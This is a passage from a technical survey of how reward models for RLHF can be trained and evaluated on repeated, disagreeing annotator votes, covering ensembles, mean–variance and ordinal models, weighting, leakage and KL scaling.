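Their first method uses two votes from the same person. If one person judges the same pair twice, and the answers are independent given that person's gap, both votes go to A with probability σ(Δ)². In the first example this happens 35.7% of the time on average, compared with 23.2% if everyone had the same gap of −0.07. The excess measures how much people differ, which can't be measured with only one vote per person. In practice, the researchers train a model on pairs of different questions answered by the same person and use it to predict these probabilities. Asking the same question twice would be more direct, but people who remember their first answer would seem more consistent than they are.

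They then correct the predicted vote fraction. For a mean gap m and a variance V in gaps between people, it is approximately

σ(m) + ½σ″(m)·V.

The second derivative σ″ is negative for positive m, so disagreement moves the predicted vote share towards an even split. In the example, the true mean (0.53) and variance (6.0) give a corrected prediction of 0.45, much closer to the actual 0.48 than the uncorrected 0.63.

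The method's weak point is its estimate of V, which it infers from the spread in vote probabilities. That spread understates large gaps because σ flattens. Near a gap of zero, the method estimates V as 2.0 instead of 6.0. The correction then moves the fitted gap for the pooled votes from −0.07 to −0.15, away from the true mean (taking the solution nearest zero). Tripling the correction's strength gives +0.14, which at least has the right sign. This is consistent with the synthetic experiment by Shirali and colleagues, where corrections stronger than the theory recommends worked better. However, the method is least accurate for the pairs people disagree on most, where it also matters most.

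Their second method is exact, but it needs a vote on every pair from each type of annotator. It keeps only the unanimous pairs. With m equally common types (m now being a number of types), the odds that all of them choose A rather than all choosing B are

∏ σ(Δ_u)/σ(−Δ_u) = e^(ΣΔ_u),

and the exponent is m times the average gap. Training with −log σ(mΔ) on unanimous votes for A, and the mirror image for B, therefore recovers the average. If the types in the example are one with a gap of 4 and two with −1.2, all three choose A 5.3% of the time and B 1.1% of the time. The ratio is e^1.6, which gives an average gap of 1.6/3 = 0.53.

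About 94% of the records go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that depends on the responses only through the trained model and consistently finds the optimal policy must ignore the pairs with disagreement. The method works only if every type votes exactly once, so keeping the unanimous pairs from an ordinary dataset doesn't achieve the same thing. If the m votes come from people picked at random, the odds of a unanimous vote for A rather than B are (p/(1 − p))^m, where p is the share of the population that prefers A, and the fitted gap is again −0.07.

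They tested it with Llama-3-8B on a public dataset of chatbot conversations, relabelled by three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length responses. A reward model trained on one vote per pair, from a randomly chosen type, agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and the unanimity loss raised this to 93.9%. But they redrew the three votes for each pair until all three matched, so no pair was lost. At the unanimity rate in the example above, that would take about 47 votes per pair. As a more practical alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

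Averaging also assumes that a gap of 4 means the same for every annotator. Under the BT model, a gap measures how consistently a person votes for one response, and that consistency may reflect careful reading as much as strong feeling. In the scale model of annotator reliability, an annotator with γ = 2 has gaps twice as large as one with the same tastes and γ = 1, and so has twice the influence on the average. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that choosing how to aggregate is a social and policy question as well as a technical one. They add that in some cases it is doubtful that a reward function exists, and the objective would then have to refer to choice probabilities, which vote fractions estimate directly.

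## Reward models that predict disagreement

Suppose ten annotators split 5–5 on two nearly identical emails because they have no reason to prefer either. Another ten split 5–5 on a short and a long explanation of the same theorem because half want the short one and half want the long one. The BT model gives both pairs a reward gap of zero. That describes the emails well enough, but it doesn't show that either explanation will disappoint half its readers. A developer who knew this might offer both versions or ask the user which they want.

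Changing the loss wouldn't help, because the two vote records are identical. Distinguishing indifference from division requires other evidence: comparisons with further responses, ratings of single responses, or repeated votes from the same person. Repeated votes help because an indifferent person will change their answer about half the time, while someone with a firm preference won't.

Two earlier studies tried to capture disagreement by replacing the single score with a distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues, in *Distributional Preference Learning*, predicted either a mean and a variance for each response or a probability for each of several reward levels. Zhang and colleagues, in *Diverging Preferences*, used such distributions to look for pairs on which annotators disagree. In newer work, Fang and colleagues fix an ambiguity in the mean–variance model, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic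 Reward from Preferences* develops the version with levels further. These newer papers mostly measure how well their models rank responses and don't test whether the predicted spread is larger where real annotators disagree, so they haven't replaced the earlier work on that question.

### A mean and a variance for each response

In the mean–variance model, a voter's impression of response A is a draw from a normal distribution with mean r_A and standard deviation s_A. The voter picks whichever response makes the better impression, so

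P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If every response had the same s, this would be Thurstone's model, which is almost the same as BT.

A vote fraction determines only the ratio inside Φ. For the 4–1 pair the ratio is 0.84, so a mean gap of 0.84 with a combined spread of 1 and a gap of 8.4 with a spread of 10 fit equally well. For a 5–5 pair the ratio is zero, so the means are equal and the spread could have any value. Only the sum s_A² + s_B² enters the formula, so the votes also can't show which of the two responses people disagree about.

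Comparing more responses to the same prompt helps determine their means and standard deviations. With m responses there are 2m unknowns, but Fang and colleagues show that votes can never determine two of them, because adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, changes no probability. That leaves 2m − 2 unknowns, and comparing every pair of responses gives m(m − 1)/2 vote fractions. Two responses give one fraction for two unknowns, three responses give three fractions for four unknowns, and four responses are the fewest that give as many fractions as unknowns, with six of each. Most preference datasets have fewer than six comparisons per prompt. Because no vote compares responses to different prompts, each prompt can also have its own multiplier, so a standard deviation of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another is not evidence that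 people disagree more about the first.

The remedy that Fang and colleagues propose is to add two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, to individual responses. The labels record whether the response's quality reaches a lower threshold τ₁ and a higher one τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the probabilities of reaching each threshold. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

For example, if the thresholds are at −1 and 1, a response that reaches the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 2 and r = 1. A second response that reaches them 98% and 50% of the time has z₁ ≈ 2 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and r = 1. Votes between the two would split evenly, but the anchors show that people disagree more about the first.

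The network is a language model with two outputs per response, one for the mean and one for the variance. Its loss is the cross-entropy between the vote fraction and the probability above, plus a constant λ times a second cross-entropy for the three anchor outcomes (below both thresholds, between them, above both). Fang and colleagues prove that the errors in the mean and the standard deviation both shrink at the rate N^(−α/(2α + d)), where N is the smaller of the number of pairs and the number of anchored responses, α measures how smooth the true functions are, and d is the number of features. With one feature and α = 2, the rate is N^(−0.4). With the thousands of features in a language model's last layer, the exponent is nearly zero, so the theorem is little help in estimating how much data a real reward model would need.

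The more serious difficulty is that the proof assumes the anchors come from the same varied impressions as the votes, so that a response half the annotators find excellent should reach the upper threshold about half the time. In the experiments on real preference data, the anchor labels instead came from one external reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, or from one DeepSeek-V4 judge at temperature 0, with thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. A single fixed scorer gives a response the same label every time, so the spread that the anchors identify reflects, at least in part, how hard that label is for the network to predict. Human ratings would fit the assumption better, and HelpSteer2 already has three to five for each response.

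The formula also treats the impressions of A and B as independent. Suppose A and B are two versions of a joke that half the annotators love and half find offensive, and everyone thinks A is slightly better worded. The annotators' impressions of each version vary widely, but they all choose A. If the mean gap is 0.2 and each version has a standard deviation of 2, the formula predicts that only 53% will choose A.

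### Results with anchors

Fang and colleagues trained models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models. They dropped every pair with tied votes, which removes the most contested pairs along with those that annotators found equal. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on RewardBench. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, so lower is better.

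| Model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, Brier | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT, vote fractions | 72.6% | 0.203 | 87.1% | 0.130 |
| BT, majority labels | 69.0% | 0.244 | 85.1% | 0.141 |
| Mean–variance, no anchors | 78.3% | 0.178 | 88.2% | 0.119 |
| Skywork anchors | 82.9% | 0.151 | 88.0% | 0.129 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | 80.7% | 0.164 | 88.8% | 0.117 |
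| DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 83.1% | 0.158 | 87.6% | 0.132 |

Anchors clearly helped on MultiPref but made little difference on HelpSteer2. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, all twelve models scored between 59.9% and 61.8%.

Some of the gains may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the anchored models imitated a better model. They received extra labels from a strong scorer, and the baselines didn't. Skywork's own accuracy on RewardBench is 93.1%, higher than that of any model trained with its labels. Imitation can't explain all of the gains, though, since the model trained on MultiPref with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors slightly beat Flash's own 81.7%. A BT model given the same quality labels as an additional training signal would separate the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include one.

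The best evidence that anchors recover the variance comes from a simulation with known true values. Fang and colleagues drew several votes per pair (the paper gives both five and ten) and generated the anchors from the same distribution as the votes. The anchored model recovered both the means and the standard deviations, while the model without anchors did not. On real data, they report that the predicted mean and standard deviation were strongly correlated without anchors and less so with them. The lower correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the standard deviation measures disagreement.

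### An ensemble whose split matches the votes

Halpern and colleagues represent disagreement with several reward functions, each of which ranks the responses in its own way. If function j has weight α_j and the weights sum to 1, the ensemble's split on a pair is

g(A, B) = Σ α_j·1[r_j(A) > r_j(B)],

the total weight of the functions that score A higher. The ensemble is *ε-pairwise calibrated* if the mean squared difference between g and the share of the population that prefers A is at most ε. The mean runs over prompts and over pairs of responses sampled from a base model.

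Of the ten annotators from the previous section, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. No BT scores can match all three percentages. An ensemble of two reward functions comes close if one has weight 0.6 and ranks A, B, C, and the other has weight 0.4 and ranks B, C, A. It predicts 60%, 60% and 100%, for a mean squared error of 0.003. The best BT fit predicts 46%, 74% and 76%, for an error of 0.019. An ensemble can also fit the judgements of the two jokes, because every member can score version A slightly higher.

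A calibrated ensemble still can't distinguish indifference from division, since calibration depends only on which response each member scores higher. An even split among its members could reflect firm disagreement, annotators choosing at random, or mistakes. Different populations can also produce the same pairwise votes. If half the population ranks A, B, C and half ranks C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same is true if half ranks B, A, C and half ranks C, A, B, but B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the second. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim for any ensemble that matches the votes, without claiming to recover real groups of people.

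Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. But ⌈1/(4ε)⌉ members are enough for a mean squared error of at most ε, however large the population. If k annotators are drawn at random and their reward functions are weighted equally, then on a pair where a share p prefers A, the ensemble's split has variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one draw must have an error no larger than the average. Eight members are enough for an error of about 0.03, or a typical miss of 18 percentage points, and 25 members for a typical miss of 10 points.

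A further theorem limits the total weight on outliers, which it defines as reward functions whose rate of disagreement with the population exceeds β times the lowest achievable rate, plus (β + 1)√ε. It proves that this weight is at most 1/(β − 1) for any β ≥ 2. The guarantee is weak on contested data. In MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators choose the majority response, so even the best reward function disagrees with annotators 37% of the time. Once β passes 2.7, the threshold exceeds 100% and no reward function counts as an outlier, so the tightest bound the theorem can give on the outliers' weight is about 59%.

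### Training the ensemble one member at a time

Because fitting all members at once is too expensive, Halpern and colleagues add them in sequence:

1. Train the first reward function with a squared loss between σ(Δ) and the vote fraction.
2. For every pair, compute the residual, which is the vote fraction minus the current ensemble's split.
3. Train a new reward function with a squared loss between its σ(Δ) and the residual.
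4. Add it to the ensemble and choose all the weights again to minimise the squared error on the training data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the error on held-out data stops falling or the ensemble reaches a fixed size.

After averaging over the two orders in which a pair can appear, the target for σ(Δ) in step 3 is ½ plus the residual. This helps explain how the step can use a negative residual even though σ(Δ) can't be negative. If the first member picks A on a pair where A won 4–1, the residual is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the second member's target is 0.3, which favours B. On a unanimous pair that the first member ranked correctly, the target is ½. New members therefore learn mainly from pairs where the ensemble under-represents one side.

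The researchers trained eight members from Llama-3-8B on each of four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Average votes per pair | Average share choosing the majority response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (reward models) | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

On all four datasets, two to four members were enough to reach a lower squared error than any single deterministic reward could, and the gains tapered off at around six. The members also ranked new responses differently from one another, though they differed least on Reddit TL;DR.

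That baseline is weaker than it sounds. A deterministic reward predicts 100% for whichever response it scores higher, so on a pair where a share p chose the majority response, its error is at least (1 − p)². Always predicting 50% has an error of (p − ½)². The difference is ¾ − p, so the constant prediction has the lower error whenever the average majority share is below 75%, as it is on MultiPref and, narrowly, on HelpSteer2. Two equally weighted reward functions that always contradict each other produce that constant prediction. They would beat the baseline on MultiPref without having learned anything, and would also look very diverse. The results on PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR are more convincing. The main experiments omit the obvious competitor, a single BT model that predicts σ(Δ), which did much better than any deterministic ranking in the example with ten annotators (0.019 against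 0.11).

### A distribution over quality levels

The third design keeps one model but has it output a whole distribution of ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives a language model the prompt, one response and a list of criteria, and asks for a score from 1 to 9. The model doesn't need to write the score. Its probabilities for the nine digits, rescaled to sum to 1, are the distribution. If p_A(i) is the probability of rating i for A, then

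P(A rated above B) = Σ_i p_A(i)·Σ_(j<i) p_B(j).

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the chosen response, and the final reward is the average rating, Σ i·p_A(i). Using the single most likely digit instead lowered benchmark scores by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mostly because it produced many ties.

BT is a special case of the continuous version of this model, in which ratings can take any value. In BT, each response's rating is its score plus the independent, fixed-shape Gumbel noise described earlier, so the difference between two ratings has a logistic distribution with scale 1. The nine-level model doesn't fix the shape of the noise. For a response that people either love or hate, it can put half its probability on 2 and half on 8, which neither BT nor a normal distribution can represent.

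Training on votes may not produce such a distribution. As with means and variances, votes on a pair constrain only the probability that one rating exceeds the other. The paper's training data had about 130,000 pairs with one label each, so it contained no split votes. In the paper's examples of legitimate disagreement, annotators agree on which response is better but differ over how good each one is.

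Extending the loss to vote fractions also creates a problem with ties, because the formula counts only cases where one rating is higher than the other. If the model predicts that everyone would rate both emails 5, each email has zero probability of being rated higher, so a vote for either has an infinite loss. For an even split, the loss is smallest when ties are impossible, for instance if A's predicted rating is 4 or 6 with equal probability and B's is always 5. The model would then predict disagreement about an email that nobody feels strongly about. Adding half the probability of a tie to each side would fix this.

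The paper ties the ratings to absolute quality by labelling responses as bad, normal or good and assigning these labels to ratings 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. The labels serve much the same purpose as the anchors. In the simplest version, training counts only combinations of ratings that fall within the two labelled ranges. If A is good and B is normal, this version rewards ratings of 7, 8 and 9 for A equally. The final version, called region flooding, widens the set of combinations into a triangle so that a higher rating for the better response still lowers the loss.

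The experiments support the design as a way to rank responses. On the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing the ordinal loss with the BT loss cost 1.1 to 2.1 points on each benchmark. In a test on role-play dialogues, where human experts supplied the quality labels, the average scores were:

| Training method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| BT | 63.5 | 66.3 |
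| BT weighted by difference in quality level | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The second and fourth rows are the fairest comparison because both methods use the quality labels. The ordinal model leads by 1.2 and 2.3 points. The paper also reports an expected calibration error of 5.2% with quality labels and 10.6% without, compared with 26.7% for the untrained Qwen model. This error measures whether the predicted level (bad, normal or good) matches a reference label checked by GPT-4o and people, so a model can do well on it without predicting how many people would prefer a response.

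### How many votes per pair these models need

None of the three losses requires repeated votes. With unlimited pairs, one vote per pair would produce the same mean–variance model or ensemble as full vote fractions, as with the affine and squared losses discussed earlier. Extra votes reduce noise, but anonymous votes can't show why a pair splits evenly, however many there are. Comparisons among four or more responses per prompt, or several people's ratings of each response, would provide more information.

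Calibration is harder to measure. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with n votes per pair, the measured squared error exceeds the true error by the average of p(1 − p)/n. For a pair with p = 0.8, that excess is 0.16 with one vote, 0.04 with four and 0.016 with ten. A perfect ensemble tested on such pairs with four votes each would appear to be off by 20 percentage points. The excess doesn't change which of two ensembles looks better on average, but it overstates the error of both. Subtracting an estimate of the excess, p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), corrects for this but requires at least two votes per pair. None of the main experiments varied the number of votes, so how many are worth collecting is still unknown.

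### Policy training still needs one number

Reinforcement learning compares responses by a single reward, so a developer whose reward model predicts a distribution must reduce it to one number, most simply the mean. Predicting the spread may still improve the mean estimate, but the reward used to train the policy doesn't include the disagreement.

Training one policy for each reward function in an ensemble avoids the reduction. Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use the policies: show the user all their answers or a synthesis of them, pick the policy that suits the user, or sample a policy in proportion to its weight. Training several policies multiplies the compute required, and their answers may not reproduce the ensemble's split. In the earlier example, where the reference model wrote the poor response four times as often as the good one, a policy trained with β = 1 would still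 choose the good one of the two only 40% of the time. The policies reproduce the split only as β approaches zero.

Another reply is to penalise responses with high variance. Fang and colleagues score each response by a quantile of its distribution,

r + Φ⁻¹(q)·s,

which for q = 0.25 is r − 0.67s. A response with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 then scores −0.35, below one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, which scores 0.16. They tested this by sampling up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts and choosing the one with the highest quantile score. A separate reward model, UltraRM-13b, then rated the chosen responses, and lower quantiles gave better ratings. In PPO training, which used the mean without a penalty as far as the reported comparison goes, the anchored models held up while majority-label BT and the unanchored mean–variance model soon deteriorated. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic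 Reward from Preferences* suggests a similar penalty for its rating distributions but leaves it to future work.

UltraRM-13b applies only one standard, so the experiment shows that uncertain responses tend to be worse by that standard. It can't show whether the penalty is fair to people who disagree, because that depends on which response the model attributes the disagreement to. In the admissions chatbot example, suppose that a third of users have a gap of 4 in favour of mentioning the Pell Grant and the rest have a gap of −1.2. If the model attributes all the disagreement to the answer that mentions the grant, that answer has a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 2.45, and its penalised score is −1.1. The answer that omits the grant scores 0 and wins. If the model attributes the disagreement to the answer that omits the grant, that answer scores −2.2 and loses to the other, which scores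 0. The votes are the same in both cases, so the winner depends on the anchors or on whatever else determines the variance. An anchor from a single scorer doesn't measure how low-income students would rate either answer.

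## Training and evaluating a reward model on repeated judgements

Developers who train a reward model that gives each response a single score still have to decide how to arrange the votes into training rows, how much weight to give each row, and how to test the result. Some of these decisions change what the model learns even when the loss stays the same.

### One row per vote or one row per pair

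A training set can hold one row for each vote, or one row for each pair, with the vote fraction as a soft label and n as a weight. At any fixed setting of the network's weights, the two layouts give the same total gradient over the full dataset. But training changes the weights after every batch, so the runs differ. For MultiPref's 10,461 pairs, with four votes each and batches of 256 rows, one epoch (a full pass through the data) looks like this:

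| | One row per vote | One row per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 41,844 | 10,461 |
| Responses the network must score | 83,688 | 20,922 |
| Times the network sees each pair | 4 | 1 |
| Weight updates | 164 | 41 |

If a developer trains on each layout for one epoch and the results differ, the cause may be that one network received four times as many updates. Training on the pair rows for four epochs removes this difference.

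Vote rows also add noise to each batch. If every pair had split 4–1, the average label would typically differ from 0.8 by 0.025 in a batch of 256 votes and by 0.004 in a batch of 10,240. Soft labels would average exactly 0.8 at either batch size.

A little label noise may help when the network sees the same data many times. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested this on CIFAR-10H, the image dataset with about 50 labels per image. They trained a classifier for 200 epochs, either on soft labels or on a single vote per image that changed from epoch to epoch. They drew 5 to 50 votes per image for training and measured cross-entropy against the full set of labels, where lower is better:

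| Votes per image | Soft label | One vote per epoch, in rotation | One vote per epoch, drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.560 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.537 | 0.549 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.512 | 0.517 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.524 | 0.529 |

Single votes did better at every size, although five runs per setting are too few to settle any one comparison. The gains were largest for images whose few votes misrepresented the full set. This suggests that a network can memorise the sampling error in a fixed soft label, and that changing the vote makes this harder. When the networks trained on the full label distributions, soft labels and random votes performed about the same (0.510 and 0.505), while majority labels did much worse (0.728).

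The advantage probably doesn't carry over to reward models, which often train for only one epoch. The rotation would then show the network one vote per pair and leave the others unused. Pair rows use every vote with a quarter of the compute, so they are the better default.

### InstructGPT and correlated comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes a similar problem. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so it could contribute to eight separate updates.

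To fix this, the researchers put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch element. The network then scores each of the nine responses once and computes all 36 reward gaps from those scores, whereas processing the pairs separately would mean running the network 72 times. The researchers report much higher accuracy and much lower loss on validation data.

They also divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, so a pair has a weight of 1/6 if the labeller ranked four responses and 1/36 if they ranked nine. Lambert explains that prompts with more responses would otherwise dominate the loss.

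Shuffling votes as separate rows creates the same kind of repetition, since five votes on a pair present the same two responses five times. Conflicting votes limit the harm because the loss on a 4–1 pair has a finite minimiser, but the loss on a unanimous pair has none. Using one row per pair removes the repetition from multiple votes, and grouping pairs by prompt removes the repetition from shared responses. A developer can do both by scoring each response to a prompt once and summing the weighted cross-entropies of all the prompt's pairs.

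### Choosing the weights

With pair rows, the developer has to choose the weights explicitly. Suppose three pairs have 1, 4 and 40 votes:

| Weighting | 1 vote | 4 votes | 40 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By n | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capped at 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Effective number of votes, ρ = 0.2 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Weighting each pair by its number of votes, n, suits independent votes that a Bradley–Terry model can fit, while equal weights are safer if contested pairs received extra votes. Capping the weights is a compromise for datasets where a few pairs have very many votes. Weighting by the effective number of votes has a similar effect, but it also reduces the weight of pairs below the cap.

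Dividing each batch's loss by the total weight in that batch is a common implementation error that can undo this choice, because it makes a pair's influence depend on the other pairs in the batch. Suppose half the pairs have weight 9, half have weight 1, and each batch contains two pairs. A pair with weight 9 supplies 90% of the loss weight when its partner has weight 1 and 50% when its partner has weight 9, or 70% on average. A pair with weight 1 averages 30%, so the ratio of influence is 2.3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Larger batches reduce the error, and dividing by the average weight over the whole dataset removes it.

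### Keeping test pairs out of training

When each vote has its own row, test data can easily leak into training. Assigning rows to the training and test sets at random will put votes from most pairs in both. Suppose each pair has five votes, one of them in the test set, and each vote favours the better response with probability 0.7. A network that has only memorised the majority of the other four votes, and guesses when they tie, will predict the test vote correctly 61% of the time, even though it could only guess on new pairs. If the probability is 0.9, its test accuracy rises to 88%.

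The developer should split the data by prompt rather than by pair, because the same response can appear in several pairs. Otherwise, a network that has learned from A against B and B against C can work out A against C without judging the text. The InstructGPT paper went further and split its data by user, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both training and test data. If the training weights depend on estimates of each annotator's reliability, those estimates must also exclude the test votes.

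### Reward scale and the KL penalty

The labels also affect how far later policy training moves the language model. Standard RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the language model before reinforcement learning. For one prompt, the objective is

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = −β·KL(π‖π*) + constant,

where π* is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). The right-hand side is largest when the divergence is zero, so π* is the optimal policy. Multiplying every reward by t changes the exponent to tr/β, which is the same as dividing β by t.

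For example, when each vote has a 70% chance of being right, training on the majority label from nine votes inflates the reward gap from 0.85 to 2.21, a factor of 2.6. With β = 1, the accurate gap multiplies the odds of the better response by 2.3, while the inflated gap multiplies them by 9.1. Using the accurate gap but reducing β to about 0.38 would have the same effect as this inflation.

If the two reward models differ only by a constant factor, rescaling removes the difference. The developer can choose the t that minimises the cross-entropy between held-out votes and σ(Δ/t), where Δ is the difference between the two responses' rewards, then divide all rewards by t. Multiplying the KL penalty coefficient β by t instead gives the same optimal policy. Shifting all the rewards, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT to give human-written demonstrations an average score of zero, doesn't correct the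 scale.

Rescaling can't fully correct for majority labels when they inflate some reward gaps more than others. With nine votes per pair, majority labels turn a true gap of 0.41 into 1.01 and a true gap of 2.20 into 7.02. Dividing by 2.5 corrects the first but leaves the second at 2.8. A dataset that mixes prompts with one vote per pair and prompts with nine has a similar problem, because the right factor is 1 for some prompts and about 2.6 for others. Rescaling by a positive factor also can't change which response a model ranks higher.

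Sun and colleagues' argument implies that the scale of the rewards doesn't matter for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Without a KL penalty, the scale also doesn't change which policy has the highest average reward, although it can affect how training reaches that policy.

This matters for interpreting *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), which trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. It treated each model in turn as the true reward and measured how much of the possible improvement a policy lost by optimising one of the other nine instead. Accuracy predicted this shortfall fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, but models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Calibration error hardly predicted the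 shortfall (0.17 and 0.06).

The experiments used best-of-n sampling and PPO with the KL penalty set to zero, so an error in the reward's scale couldn't change the optimal policy. They therefore don't show whether calibration matters for RLHF, and testing that would require repeating them with a fixed positive KL coefficient β.

### What a perfect model would score

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A. A model that predicts this probability exactly will still match a single new vote only 70% of the time. Its average cross-entropy on such votes will be 0.611, which is the entropy of a 70–30 split and the lowest any model can achieve. The same model will match 84% of majority labels from five votes and 90% from nine. Accuracies from test sets with different numbers of votes per label are therefore not comparable.

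Testing on majority labels also favours inflated rewards. If 70% of annotators prefer one response, a model that correctly predicts 70% has a cross-entropy of 0.44 against the majority votes of nine annotators. A model that predicts 90% has a lower cross-entropy of 0.32, although it overestimates the share of annotators who prefer that response. Researchers who both train and test on majority labels will not notice the inflation.

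The agreement rate between annotators gives a range for the highest accuracy a reward model could reach in predicting individual judgements. In the InstructGPT study, training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the reward models predicted their preferences with 72.4% accuracy. If a share p of labellers prefers the more popular response, two randomly chosen labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If all pairs were equally contested, 72.6% agreement would mean p = 0.836, so a perfect model would be right 83.6% of the time. If labellers were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling would be 72.6%. The reward models could therefore have been almost at their ceiling or as much as 11 points below it. Collecting several judgements on each test pair would narrow the range.

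Overall accuracy also doesn't show where the errors are. Errors on pairs where nearly everyone agrees are worse than errors on pairs that split 5–4, so evaluations should report accuracy separately for each level of agreement. However, these groups are unreliable when each pair has few votes. If 80% of the population prefers A, five votes will all favour A about a third of the time. A prediction of 80% for that pair is correct, but it would look too cautious in a group labelled "unanimous". To avoid this, a developer with four votes per pair can use two to form the groups and the other two to score the model.

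The natural measure of the size of the gaps is the KL divergence from the vote fraction to the prediction. Like the squared error of an ensemble, it stays above zero on average when there are few votes, even for a perfect model. For pairs with a 70–30 population split and five votes, a perfect model has an average divergence of 0.12. This floor doesn't affect comparisons between models.

*ResponseRank* also proposes the Pearson distance correlation, the correlation between the absolute true reward gaps and the absolute predicted gaps. Because it ignores the signs, it measures the size of a preference separately from its direction. But it can't detect inflation, since it doesn't change if every predicted reward doubles. Real datasets also don't contain the true rewards, though a smoothed log-odds of the vote fraction could stand in for the true gap.

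The test votes should also include some from annotators who supplied no training data. The InstructGPT researchers divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new labellers' preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training data. The drop is small, though all the labellers worked from the same instructions. MultiPref's annotator identifiers would allow the same test, ideally on new prompts as well.

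Calibration against a benchmark's answers differs from calibration against votes. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures how well the scores of Bradley–Terry reward models predict which of four responses is correct in RewardBench 2. If annotators split 70–30 on a factual question, a model calibrated to their votes should predict 70%, while one that reliably identifies the correct answer should be nearly certain, so no single reward scale can satisfy both aims on that question.

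### Comparing label treatments in full training runs

In an early comparison, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used reward models in place of human voters. The paper trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, changing only the order of the data, and averaged their reward gaps between the chosen and rejected response in each pair. For about a quarter of the pairs the average was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher, despite having trained on the opposite label.

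GPT-4's judgements followed the same pattern, matching the original label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the largest average gap, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of those with the most negative gap. The researchers also divided the training data into tenths by average gap and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths made those pairs useful for training.

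They then compared ordinary training with four alternatives: flipping suspect labels, adding a margin equal to the average gap, doing both, or combining the margin with smoothed labels for the suspect pairs. (The printed formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would not affect training, so this is presumably a misprint.) Which method looked best depended on the test labels. Ordinary training and the margin alone scored highest on the original validation labels, peaking after about 4,500 steps and then declining. The accuracy of these two methods fluctuated on labels from GPT-4 and on the pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original label, while the three methods that flipped or smoothed labels were more stable and more accurate overall.

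The difference persisted when the researchers used the reward models in PPO, which they ran without a KL penalty. The policy moved away from its starting point rapidly and erratically late in the run if the reward model had been trained in the ordinary way or with the margin alone, but it moved steadily with the other three reward models. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the policies trained with each of the four alternatives to the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, clearly on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and less clearly on 100 ordinary requests.

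These "votes" are much weaker evidence than votes from ten people, because all ten models learned from the same labels. A negative average shows that a label conflicts with the general pattern of the dataset, but the label may still be correct. HH-RLHF combines preferences for helpful answers with preferences for harmless ones, so a label that follows the less common standard could look like an error. The evaluation also relied on GPT-4 for the alternative test labels and on GPT-4 Turbo for the final judgements.

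Among newer experiments, the one by Fang and colleagues described earlier is the most direct comparison using real votes. Training on vote fractions gave higher accuracy on RewardBench than training on majority labels. Both methods use one row per pair, so the number of rows can't explain the difference. However, RewardBench doesn't measure whether the model's predictions match the vote fractions of new annotators.

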